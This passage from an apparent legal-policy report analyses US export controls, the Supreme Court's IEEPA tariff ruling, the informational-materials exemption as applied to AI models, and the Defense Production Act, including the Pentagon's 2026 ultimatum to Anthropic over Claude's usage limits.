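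| BIS punished the company for speech | Yes | The company could win with good evidence of motive | Weeks for a temporary order; six months or more for a full ruling |
| BIS gave no notice or hearing | Yes | The company probably loses | Several months |
| BIS treated a similar rival better | Yes | The company probably loses | Several months |

The company's best statutory argument is that BIS imposed a penalty without the hearing that the statute clearly requires. The government would answer that it had only reassessed the risk, not punished a violation. In an ultra vires case, a court would be unlikely to investigate whether that was true.

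The due process claim has a similar weakness. BIS's regulations let it revoke a license without notice, so the company would struggle to show that it had a secure right to keep one. Under equal protection, the government normally needs only a rational reason for treating two businesses differently, and courts are reluctant to second-guess highly discretionary decisions about individuals.

The First Amendment claim would depend on the President's motive, because the company would have to prove that the criticism led to the revocation. The four-day gap and the rival's treatment would be useful evidence, and a public boast by an official would be stronger. The government could still win by showing, perhaps with classified evidence, that it would have revoked the licenses anyway. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction on a similar claim against the Pentagon in March 2026, according to Raw Story's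 *Trump's bid to blacklist Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). In August, a judge ruled that there had been "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The chip maker would also have more reason to sue than Nvidia has over the 25 percent tariff, since it would have no licensed sales left to protect. Even if it won, BIS could reconsider the licenses and refuse them for a new reason, or process future applications very slowly. The company normally could not recover damages for lost sales.

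It could appeal within Commerce instead, but the head of BIS decides such appeals, and they can take months. PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal* (2026) describes a three-and-a-half-month appeal against a temporary export ban. The department dismissed the appeal as moot because the ban had expired in 2023.

### Should courts have more power?

The government has good reasons to want limited judicial review. A decision to list a company may depend on an informant or an intercepted message, and explaining it could expose the source. Judges also know less than diplomats about how a ruling might affect negotiations with China or an ally. The government also needs to act quickly, because a court can't recover chips that have already been shipped.

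But courts already apply the APA to economic sanctions under IEEPA, which raise many of the same problems. Judges can read classified evidence in private, and they give the government wide leeway. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit partly sided with a drone maker in a dispute over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies because the government had not publicly stated a rationale for its decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. The need for speed is a reason to let export controls take effect before a court reviews them, but not a reason to deny companies that review afterwards.

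Some improvements would not require Congress. Moloney proposes that BIS set realistic deadlines for deciding requests to leave the Entity List and get more staff to handle them. Teter wants judges to read ECRA in line with international law, so that the statute would not cover foreign sales with no real connection to American security.

Congress could go further by restoring APA review for arbitrariness while keeping the exemption from advance public comment. To reduce the risk of releasing dangerous chips, it could tell judges to leave a control in force while BIS supplies any missing reasons for it. It could also restore court appeals for companies that Commerce has penalized.

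Broader judicial review would do less to restrain a President who allows too many exports, because few people have standing to challenge a license that both the buyer and the seller want. The President is also not an "agency" under the APA, so a challenger would usually have to sue the officials who carried out the order.

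## The Supreme Court's tariff ruling and what emergency economic powers still allow

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with importers who had challenged President Trump's tariffs. It ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let a President impose tariffs. The ruling did not change the parts of the law that matter most to AI companies. A President who declares an emergency can still ban exports, forbid dealings with foreigners and freeze foreign-owned property.

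### How IEEPA works

To use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA), a President must first declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, publish the declaration and notify Congress. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President may use the Act's powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

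IEEPA's main clause pairs nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, making 99 possible combinations by Justice Elena Kagan's count in her opinion in the tariff case. The President may, for example, "block", "regulate" or "prohibit" the export, import, use or transfer of property. Each combination requires property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest", so IEEPA does not apply to a purely American deal. The President can also demand records and sworn reports about covered transactions, so a cloud provider might have to disclose what its foreign customers are doing.

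The President can use IEEPA without first holding a hearing, ordering a study or taking public comments. The law calls for consultation with Congress "in every possible instance", an immediate report and further reports every six months, but it does not require Congress's consent.

An emergency lasts a year, and the President can renew it any number of times by publishing a notice. Presidents Bush and Obama renewed the Zimbabwe sanctions every year from 2004 to 2011, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared in 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis. A threat that has lasted more than four decades is hard to call unusual, but courts have not required Presidents to explain why it still is.

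Congress rarely ends an emergency. The National Emergencies Act requires each house to consider a vote every six months, but for decades both houses ignored this requirement. The President can also veto a resolution, though President Biden signed one in April 2023 that ended the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it. Congress does not appear to have ended any IEEPA emergency this way. In October 2025 the Senate passed resolutions against the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada, Brazil and the world as a whole, but none got more than 52 votes. House leaders avoided a vote for most of that year through rules that stopped days from counting toward the Act's deadlines.

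### A year of tariffs

The tariff case concerned emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. In response to the drug emergency, Trump put a 25 percent duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. In response to the deficit emergency, he added at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He then changed the rates often. In April 2025 he raised the deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent. Other tariff laws would have slowed him down because they limit the rate or the duration, or require an investigation first.

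Two small businesses sued in a federal district court in Washington. Five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. Both courts ruled against the President within months, but the lower courts put those decisions on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The first of the unlawful tariffs began on February 4, 2025. Customs stopped collecting them on February 24, 2026, just as a temporary duty under another trade law began, according to Marianas Variety's *Trump warns countries that 'play games' with US trade deals will face higher tariffs*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, put the amount at stake for importers at $166 billion.

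The Supreme Court gave no instructions about refunds. Customs made the first payments around May 11 and had returned about $100 billion, including interest, by July 31, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). By then Customs had accepted claims for about $128.7 billion. Treasury data show $134 billion in customs refunds of all kinds from May to September, as Baranovsky (2026) reported in *Charted*. In November, lawyers for a class of importers asked a court to order the government to pay every eligible importer automatically.

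A chip maker that won a case against an unlawful export ban would get no such refund for its lost sales.

### Why the justices disagreed

The government relied on the President's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the law never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. In IEEPA, "regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the law partly unconstitutional. No earlier President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the law's nearly 50 years.

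Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize a power this large, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The Court used this approach in 2022 to block a vaccine mandate for 84 million people and in 2023 to stop the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. In both cases the executive branch had claimed a huge power based on general statutory language. Roberts thought the doctrine applied even more strongly to the tariffs, because taxation is one of Congress's central powers and the government had predicted effects worth trillions of dollars.

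Kagan had dissented in earlier cases of this kind, objecting that the doctrine lets judges cancel broad powers that Congress did grant. In the tariff case, she wrote for herself and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson that the President lost under ordinary rules of interpretation, so the Court did not need the doctrine. Jackson added that the committee reports on IEEPA and its predecessor showed that Congress had not meant to authorize tariffs.

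Even the justices who used the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress by requiring officials to show clear authority for any extraordinary power they claim. Barrett sees it as part of finding the most natural reading of a statute, and she objects to judges choosing a less natural reading to keep power in Congress. A company fighting an emergency order on AI would probably prefer Gorsuch's version because it requires more from the government.

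Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon imposed a 10 percent import surcharge in 1971, and a court upheld it under the same words in IEEPA's predecessor. Kavanaugh also found the majority's result odd, because under it a President could block all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. Roberts answered that a tax, however small, differs in kind from a ban.

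Kavanaugh's other argument, which matters more for AI, was that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, where Congress often gives Presidents broad powers on purpose. Gorsuch replied that the doctrine may carry less weight when a President also has independent constitutional power, such as command of the armed forces, but that Trump had admitted to having none over peacetime tariffs. In a separate dissent, Thomas went further than Kavanaugh, arguing that Congress may hand its power over foreign trade to the President because importing is a privilege and not a right.

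Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters, plus Kagan and the two justices who joined her opinion. The Court has not tested that count in another case, but a company challenging an emergency chip order cannot assume that five justices will read IEEPA narrowly just because the order is important.

### IEEPA's record with technology

Presidents relied on IEEPA for ordinary export controls for all but about nine months of the 24 years before the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law in 2018. The previous statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had a sunset clause, and Congress let the law lapse in 1994 and again in 2001. Each time, the President declared uncontrolled exports a national emergency and used IEEPA to keep the existing rules in force, so the sunset clause did not force him to return to Congress.

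IEEPA is also the legal basis for rules on foreign technology suppliers. In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over technology from foreign adversaries in American networks. The Commerce Department later used the resulting powers to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and to keep certain Chinese and Russian technology out of internet-connected cars. The rules also list AI among the technologies that Commerce may review, so they could support restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese models.

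In August 2023 Biden declared another emergency, over Chinese progress in sensitive technologies. Since January 2025, Treasury rules based on that declaration have barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese AI companies. The ban covers companies that develop models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. In December 2025 Congress gave outbound investment controls their own statutory basis in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill.

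None of these programs raises revenue, so the tariff ruling does not threaten them directly. Through them, the government has also built a long record of using IEEPA to stop technology transactions, a record it did not have for tariffs.

### Four orders a President might give

If a President banned sales of advanced AI chips to Japan during a trade dispute, IEEPA's text would cover the order. The law lets a President "prohibit" the "exportation" of property in which a foreign buyer has an interest, and a Japanese buyer has an interest in the chips it has ordered. The law has no exception for allies. The majority in the tariff case also treated blocking trade as a normal use of IEEPA.

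The emergency itself would be easier to challenge, on the grounds that a trade dispute with Japan is not an unusual and extraordinary threat or that a chip ban does not "deal with" it. The Court of International Trade accepted a similar argument in 2025, when it ruled that the drug tariffs only created leverage over other governments and did not deal with drug trafficking. The Supreme Court did not decide the point, and Kavanaugh dismissed it in a footnote. The President would probably win but would have little reason to take the risk, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could impose the same ban under ECRA without any emergency and with less court review.

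IEEPA would be more useful for an order that bars American cloud providers from renting computing power to foreign customers, because BIS has generally not treated remote access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS clear authority over such access. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS had tried to work around this limit by warning cloud providers that a foreign customer might transfer a trained model's weights abroad, which would be an export.

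IEEPA can apply even when nothing leaves the country, because it covers the "use" of property and "transactions involving" it, and a rental contract gives a foreign customer an interest in the computing power. A ban on renting to Chinese AI developers would therefore have strong support in the text. A ban on renting to any foreign customer would be riskier. American companies would lose a great deal of business, and hospitals and banks unconnected to the threat would be cut off in friendly countries. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett might see such a ban as a major question, though the government could answer that the word "prohibit" is about as clear as a statute can be.

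A freeze on a foreign-owned lab is closer to what the government already does under IEEPA. If a Chinese company owned an AI lab in California, the President could block the lab's property, and the lab would need a Treasury license to pay its staff or sell its services. The Chinese owner would keep legal title. IEEPA allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from those responsible.

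The lab would still have constitutional rights as an organization in the United States. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have obtained a warrant before freezing an Oregon charity's assets, and should have given the charity better notice of the reasons. The lab could make similar arguments, although the court left the charity's terrorism designation in place.

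The harder case is an American lab with some foreign investors, such as OpenAI, in which the Emirati investment firm MGX has a stake. A President could defend freezing the foreign investor's shares much more easily than freezing all of the lab's property. Read literally, "any interest" might allow the broader freeze because one shareholder is foreign, but that reading is doubtful because a shareholder does not normally own a company's assets.

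Some members of Congress want Presidents to use this power against companies that copy American models. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (Huizenga, 2026) would create a public list of foreign entities that extract a private model's capabilities by querying it without permission. The President could then freeze their property under IEEPA. A President could probably freeze this property already after declaring an emergency, so the bill would mainly add the list and a regular assessment.

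The tariff ruling matters most if a President tries to use emergency powers to charge a fee. Suppose a President lets foreign companies rent American AI chips, but only if the cloud provider gives the government 10 percent of the rent. IEEPA allows licenses, but six justices agreed that none of its powers includes raising revenue. Trump drew the same conclusion three days after the ruling. He complained that he could use licenses against other countries but "can't charge them a License fee", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump renews attack on US Supreme Court, vows other tariffs, licenses* (2026). If the fee applied to exported chips, the Export Clause would be a further obstacle.

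A President could still threaten a ban and withdraw it in return for a promise to invest in the United States, or ask for a nominally voluntary payment, as with Nvidia's H20. Kavanaugh is right that it seems strange to allow a ban but not a small fee. But a ban usually has a downside for the government, because American companies lose sales and complain, while a fee would give a President a financial reason to keep restrictions in place and sell exceptions.

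### Informational materials and the TikTok rulings

IEEPA's most important textual limit for AI is its exemption for information. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which barred Presidents from using IEEPA to restrict trade in publications, films and other informational materials. Justia's *1996 US Code* (1996) shows that Congress replaced the provision in 1994. The new version forbids Presidents to restrict "any information or informational materials", in any format, "directly or indirectly". A separate exemption covers personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

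The exemption stopped a presidential order in 2020. That August, Trump used IEEPA to ban dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, because of the risk that China could obtain Americans' data. Commerce then told app stores to stop offering TikTok and prepared to ban web hosting and other services the app needed.

Judge Carl Nichols, of the federal district court in Washington, blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to begin. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, blocked the remaining restrictions in a suit by three TikTok creators. Nichols blocked them too in December.

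The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos themselves. The judges answered that people could not exchange videos, photographs and art across borders without those services, so the order indirectly restricted informational materials. They also rejected the government's argument that an espionage exception applied. In December, Nichols added that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider obvious alternatives.

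These were preliminary rulings, and no appeals court reviewed them before Biden withdrew the order in June 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a separate statute requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban.

### Does the exemption cover AI?

The exemption does not protect chips, which are ordinary goods. It could matter for models and their outputs, even under ECRA, because ECRA bars the government from using export controls on items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. Courts can enforce such a clear prohibition even under the narrow *ultra vires* review that Changji Esquel had to rely on.

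A dispute from June 2026 shows how the question could arise. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce told the AI company Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials worried that the models could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned off the models for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for one of the models. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

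Commerce relied on ECRA's power over emerging "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use something else. That definition could help a challenger, because if the government controls a model as information, it has to explain why the model does not also count as information under the exemption.

The government's best answer is that the exemption excludes exports "otherwise" controlled for national security under the 1979 export law. ECRA has replaced that law, so a court would have to decide whether the exclusion now covers ECRA's controls. If it does, BIS could defeat the exemption by adding an item to its control list, and the ECRA provision preserving the exemption would have little effect. The government's position on weights also weakened in November 2026, when BIS removed the only entry on the list specifically for them.

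Published model weights have the best claim to protection because anyone can download them, as with an online book. BIS generally does not control published technology anyway. Private weights are a harder case. They are data, and the exemption applies "regardless of format", but people can't read them for ideas or entertainment, and a buyer would use them to run a machine. Treasury also reads the exemption narrowly. Its sanctions rules for Iran, for instance, do not exempt software subject to export controls. A court would probably hesitate to treat the secret weights of a leading model like a film or a newspaper.

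An AI model's output looks much more like traditional informational material, since it often consists of text, pictures or video. The government could argue that a chatbot sells a service, and Treasury's rules support that argument. They do not protect material that does not exist at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks. The TikTok rulings support the opposite view, because they protected a service on which people would share videos they had not yet made. A ban on sending finished AI-written articles abroad would probably fail. An order blocking access to a model that writes working code for cyberattacks would have a better chance, especially if it left other uses alone.

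## The Defense Production Act: from reporting duties to the threat against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President give American companies orders about their domestic business. It doesn't require a foreign buyer or, unlike IEEPA, a declared emergency. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use a much stronger part of the law to make Anthropic supply its AI model, Claude, on the Pentagon's terms.

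### The three surviving titles

The original Act had seven titles, of which Titles I, III and VII remain. Congress let several of the others expire in 1953, including the one that let the government requisition private property, so the DPA does not let a President seize a frontier lab's computers or model weights.

Title I lets the President compel a company to accept a defense contract and to perform it before its other business. It also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense.

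Priority orders are routine. The Pentagon marks a contract as a rated order, and the company must schedule it ahead of unrated work, even if that delays other customers. The company must also pass the rating on to its suppliers, so an order to a frontier lab could reach the cloud provider whose chips run the lab's models. BIS, the office that licenses chip exports, writes the rules for most of these orders. A company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject one.

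Allocation is much rarer. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relies on Baker's work for much of its analysis of the Act.

Title III provides money through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. Purchases and subsidies for a single industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress to exceed $50 million. But the President can waive this requirement during a national emergency, or by finding that a shortfall would severely harm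 national defense.

Presidents of both parties have used the waiver. President Trump invoked it in April 2026 for several kinds of energy production, including petroleum refining. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. The spending limit therefore gives Congress little control over a President who wants to exceed it.

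Title III also lets a President reward political allies. Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York was the latest project to get money. Republican support for the pipeline doesn't prove a partisan motive, because Republicans support most gas projects. Comparing it with similar projects that the administration turned down would provide better evidence.

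The government has recently used Title III to buy shares as well. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its stock and become its largest shareholder. Title III does not mention buying shares, but a President who accepts this use of the law could also try to use it to invest in an AI company.

Title VII contains definitions and several powers, including the power to demand information from industry. It also lets competitors cooperate on defense needs under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported that Trump had invoked the cooperation provision to address shortages of parts such as rocket motors. In principle, frontier labs could use the same provision to share information about dangerous model behavior.

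### Penalties and court review

The DPA's criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. If obeying a rated order makes a company late with another customer's delivery, that customer can't collect damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the DPA gives companies immunity from some claims but no right to reimbursement. Two chemical companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military during the Vietnam War, under DPA-rated contracts, and later settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. The Court refused to make the government cover the settlements. A lab that had to supply a model for military targeting could face a similar problem if the model made a deadly mistake.

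Courts have more room to review DPA orders than export decisions, most of which Congress exempted from ordinary review. The DPA exempts its regulations only from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) chapter on agency procedure, and instead requires a 30-day comment period that officials can waive in urgent cases. The APA's judicial review provisions still apply, so a company could ask a judge to set aside a DPA order from Commerce or the Pentagon as arbitrary or unauthorized.

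The wording of Title I would still help the government, because it covers whatever the President "deems" necessary or appropriate. In *Webster v. Doe*, which concerned a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that similar wording gave judges no standard for reviewing the decision under the APA. A judge would probably defer to the President on whether national defense requires Claude, but could decide independently whether Title I allows a particular kind of demand, because that is a legal question.

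### Biden's reporting order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. One section used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to require regular reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security, for example by making it much easier to create a biological weapon.

The companies had to report on their training runs, their protections against theft, who held the model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

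Until Commerce wrote a permanent definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold BIS later used in the Diffusion Rule. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their 8-bit speed, also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. When Biden signed the order, no developer had publicly reported training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

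Rozenshtein recalls that many Republicans called the order "overreach". They argued that Title VII lets the President collect information only to administer or enforce the DPA, and that safety tests on a chatbot have little to do with a law about production. The government could answer that it needs to know what a model can do before deciding whether to buy it or how urgently to protect it.

The government probably had the better reading of Title VII, since it leaves the President "discretion" to decide what information is needed. No developer appears to have challenged the requirement in court. A more convincing complaint was that Biden had changed how the government used the power. BIS had mostly used it to survey an industry at a particular time, while the order created a continuing duty for companies that might have no defense contracts.

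BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but did not finish it before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, so developers had months of warning, and the repeal freed them from an obligation without making them lose an investment. But federal officials then had to rely mostly on voluntary cooperation to learn about the safety of unreleased models. Trump could end the duty without Congress, less than 15 months after it began, because Biden had created it without Congress.

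### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic was selling Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out using it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January, Hegseth issued a memorandum giving the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to agree. He said the Pentagon could use the DPA to force Anthropic to provide the technology if it refused.

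Anthropic accepted military work in general, but it argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement. It also warned that AI could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost any American's life. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It also held that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out.

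The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace the government that commands the armed forces, but they have no say over a company's usage policy, and a commander can't stop in an emergency to ask how a supplier interprets its contract. Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon had accepted the limits and was free to buy from someone else. And if the Pentagon really had no plans for either use, the limits would have had little effect on it.

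The law forbids less than the phrase "any lawful use" might suggest. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Defense Secretary can change it. Federal agencies can also buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the Pentagon if Congress had done so.

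Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic three days, although the 180 days in his memorandum would have run into the summer. He also called the company a "supply chain risk", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that national defense required its technology. Anthropic could be called a risk because it might withhold something essential, but that would be a reason to seek more control over Claude, not to exclude it from military work.

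### Three possible demands

Hegseth did not say publicly which order he would issue, and the legal answer depends on which one it is. The table gives rough estimates for the main possibilities because no court has ruled on any of them.

| Demand | Support in Title I | Can Anthropic refuse under the regulation? | Likely winner in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access to Claude on the usual terms | Clear | Only in unusual cases | The government |
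| Claude without the contractual limits | Disputed | Arguably, unless Commerce directs otherwise | Uncertain |
| A version of Claude retrained to remove its safety restrictions | Weak | Yes, unless Commerce directs otherwise | Anthropic |

#### Priority access to the existing model

If Claude had more users than Anthropic's computers could handle, the government could almost certainly make the company serve the Pentagon first. Rozenshtein notes that agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software.

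The major questions doctrine would not help Anthropic because Congress granted this power explicitly. A First Amendment claim would also be weak, since serving one customer before another expresses no opinion.

But priority would not have settled the dispute, because a customer served first still gets Claude on Anthropic's terms. The DPA forbids suppliers to set different terms for rated orders than for comparable unrated orders, which suggests that a supplier's ordinary terms normally apply to the government too.

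#### The same model without contractual limits

The Pentagon most likely wanted Anthropic to remove the limits from the contract without changing the model's weights or capabilities. The government could describe this as the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version.

The Commerce regulation on rated orders gives Anthropic some support, because it lets a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could cite its usage policy as such terms, but it has relaxed that policy for some government customers, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis. The government could therefore argue that the terms are negotiable.

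Commerce can also direct a company to accept an order despite these grounds for refusal. Hegseth would need Commerce's help, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick serves the same President. The regulation would slow down a dispute between the Pentagon and Commerce more than it would restrain a President who wanted the order.

The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary. Read broadly, those conditions could include how the military may use Claude. A narrower reading would limit them to how the government divides up a scarce supply, as it did with metals in the Korean War.

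Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language may favor the government, and he is probably right about that language on its own. But the rule that rated orders get the same terms as comparable orders favors Anthropic, and the government has no modern example of using an allocation to rewrite a company's usage policy.

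Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, because the order would let the Pentagon decide how a leading private AI model may be used in war. That argument might fail, because Justice Gorsuch suggested in the tariff case that the doctrine may matter less when a President has independent power, such as command of the armed forces. Anthropic could reply that commanding the armed forces did not entitle President Truman to take over the steel mills.

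The First Amendment probably would not protect the contractual limits either. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to giving military recruiters the same access as other employers because they opposed the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that hosting recruiters did not mean the schools endorsed the policy. Similarly, selling Claude to the military would not necessarily mean Anthropic endorsed each use of it. Anthropic would have a stronger claim if it argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements.

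#### A retrained model

Even if Anthropic dropped the contractual limits, Claude might still refuse some military requests because the company trains it to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon could therefore demand a new version trained without those restrictions. Anthropic would have its best defense against that demand.

The main statutory question is whether the DPA can force a company to make something it doesn't already sell. Baker reports that agencies including the Department of Homeland Security think it can. He disagrees, arguing that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce regulation partly supports Baker, because it lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless Commerce directs otherwise.

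For internal research, AI developers often keep versions of their models with little safety training, and the Pentagon could ask for one. In that case, the regulation would also let a developer refuse if it makes that version only for its own use and has not filled any orders for it in the past two years.

The government's best reply relies on the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. Retraining Claude could fit that definition, but that wouldn't establish that a company must perform a service it has never offered.

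The major questions doctrine helps Anthropic more here than in a dispute over contract terms, because the government would be claiming a large power that Congress never clearly described. A judge who rejects the doctrine could reach the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, as Justice Elena Kagan did in the tariff case.

Rozenshtein compares retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. In the best-known case, which followed a shooting in San Bernardino, the FBI got into the phone without Apple's help, so the appeals courts never settled the issue. The government would have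 a stronger case against Anthropic because the DPA expressly allows some compulsion. Even so, a judge might hesitate to make a company build a product that contradicts its own design.

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude also raises a serious First Amendment question. Anthropic could argue that choosing how Claude responds is like editing, and that the government would be making the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some decisions about what appears on social media as protected expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when a company leaves such decisions to an AI system. The government could also argue that it would be the buyer, and that soldiers would not mistake a custom military model's answers for Anthropic's opinions.

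Even if the Pentagon won in court, it might not get a good model. Title I's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use it to stop Anthropic's engineers from resigning if they objected to the work. Retraining would also take time and skill, and officials might struggle to prove that a reluctant company had done it badly on purpose.

### Why a threat can work without a court ruling

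A company usually can't get a judge to decide whether an order is lawful until the government issues it. Before then, the judge would have to guess whether the order will require priority for government work, new contract terms or retraining. An official can therefore use the DPA in negotiations without having to defend a particular reading of it in court.

A company that refuses an order risks prosecution. Rozenshtein, following Bullock, expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The military might use the unrestricted model in the meantime. The company would also be in a public legal fight with a large customer while its competitors kept selling to that customer.

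The government has long used informal pressure to carry out the DPA. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued a manufacturer over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War. The government had often pressed manufacturers to put military production first without issuing formal orders. A federal appeals court accepted this as a legitimate way to carry out the Act and overturned a jury verdict against the manufacturer. But the officials in that case wanted earlier military deliveries, which they could plainly have obtained through a formal priority order. Hegseth, by contrast, was using the law to seek terms that it may not allow him to impose.

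By February 2026, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The companies made these decisions before the threat against Anthropic, so the threat can't explain them. Their decisions left Anthropic isolated and weakened the claim that the Pentagon needed Claude in particular.

Anthropic refused despite the threat, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk instead of issuing a DPA order. As a result, no judge had to decide whether Title I covers usage limits or retraining, and a future Defense Secretary can make the same threat to another lab.

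### What the sunset clause has achieved

The DPA's expiring powers most recently lapsed on October 1, 2025, when a government shutdown began. The lapse ended on November 12, when Trump signed the stopgap law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). If Hegseth had made his threat during those six weeks, he could not have carried it out under Title I.

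When the Act lapses, its provisions on voluntary agreements and on protection from damages remain because they are permanent, and existing contracts are not canceled. Presidents may also be able to use other laws. During a longer lapse in 1990 and 1991, which overlapped with the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush relied partly on an old section of the draft law to keep giving military orders priority. That section covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, so it suits rocket parts much better than access to an AI model.

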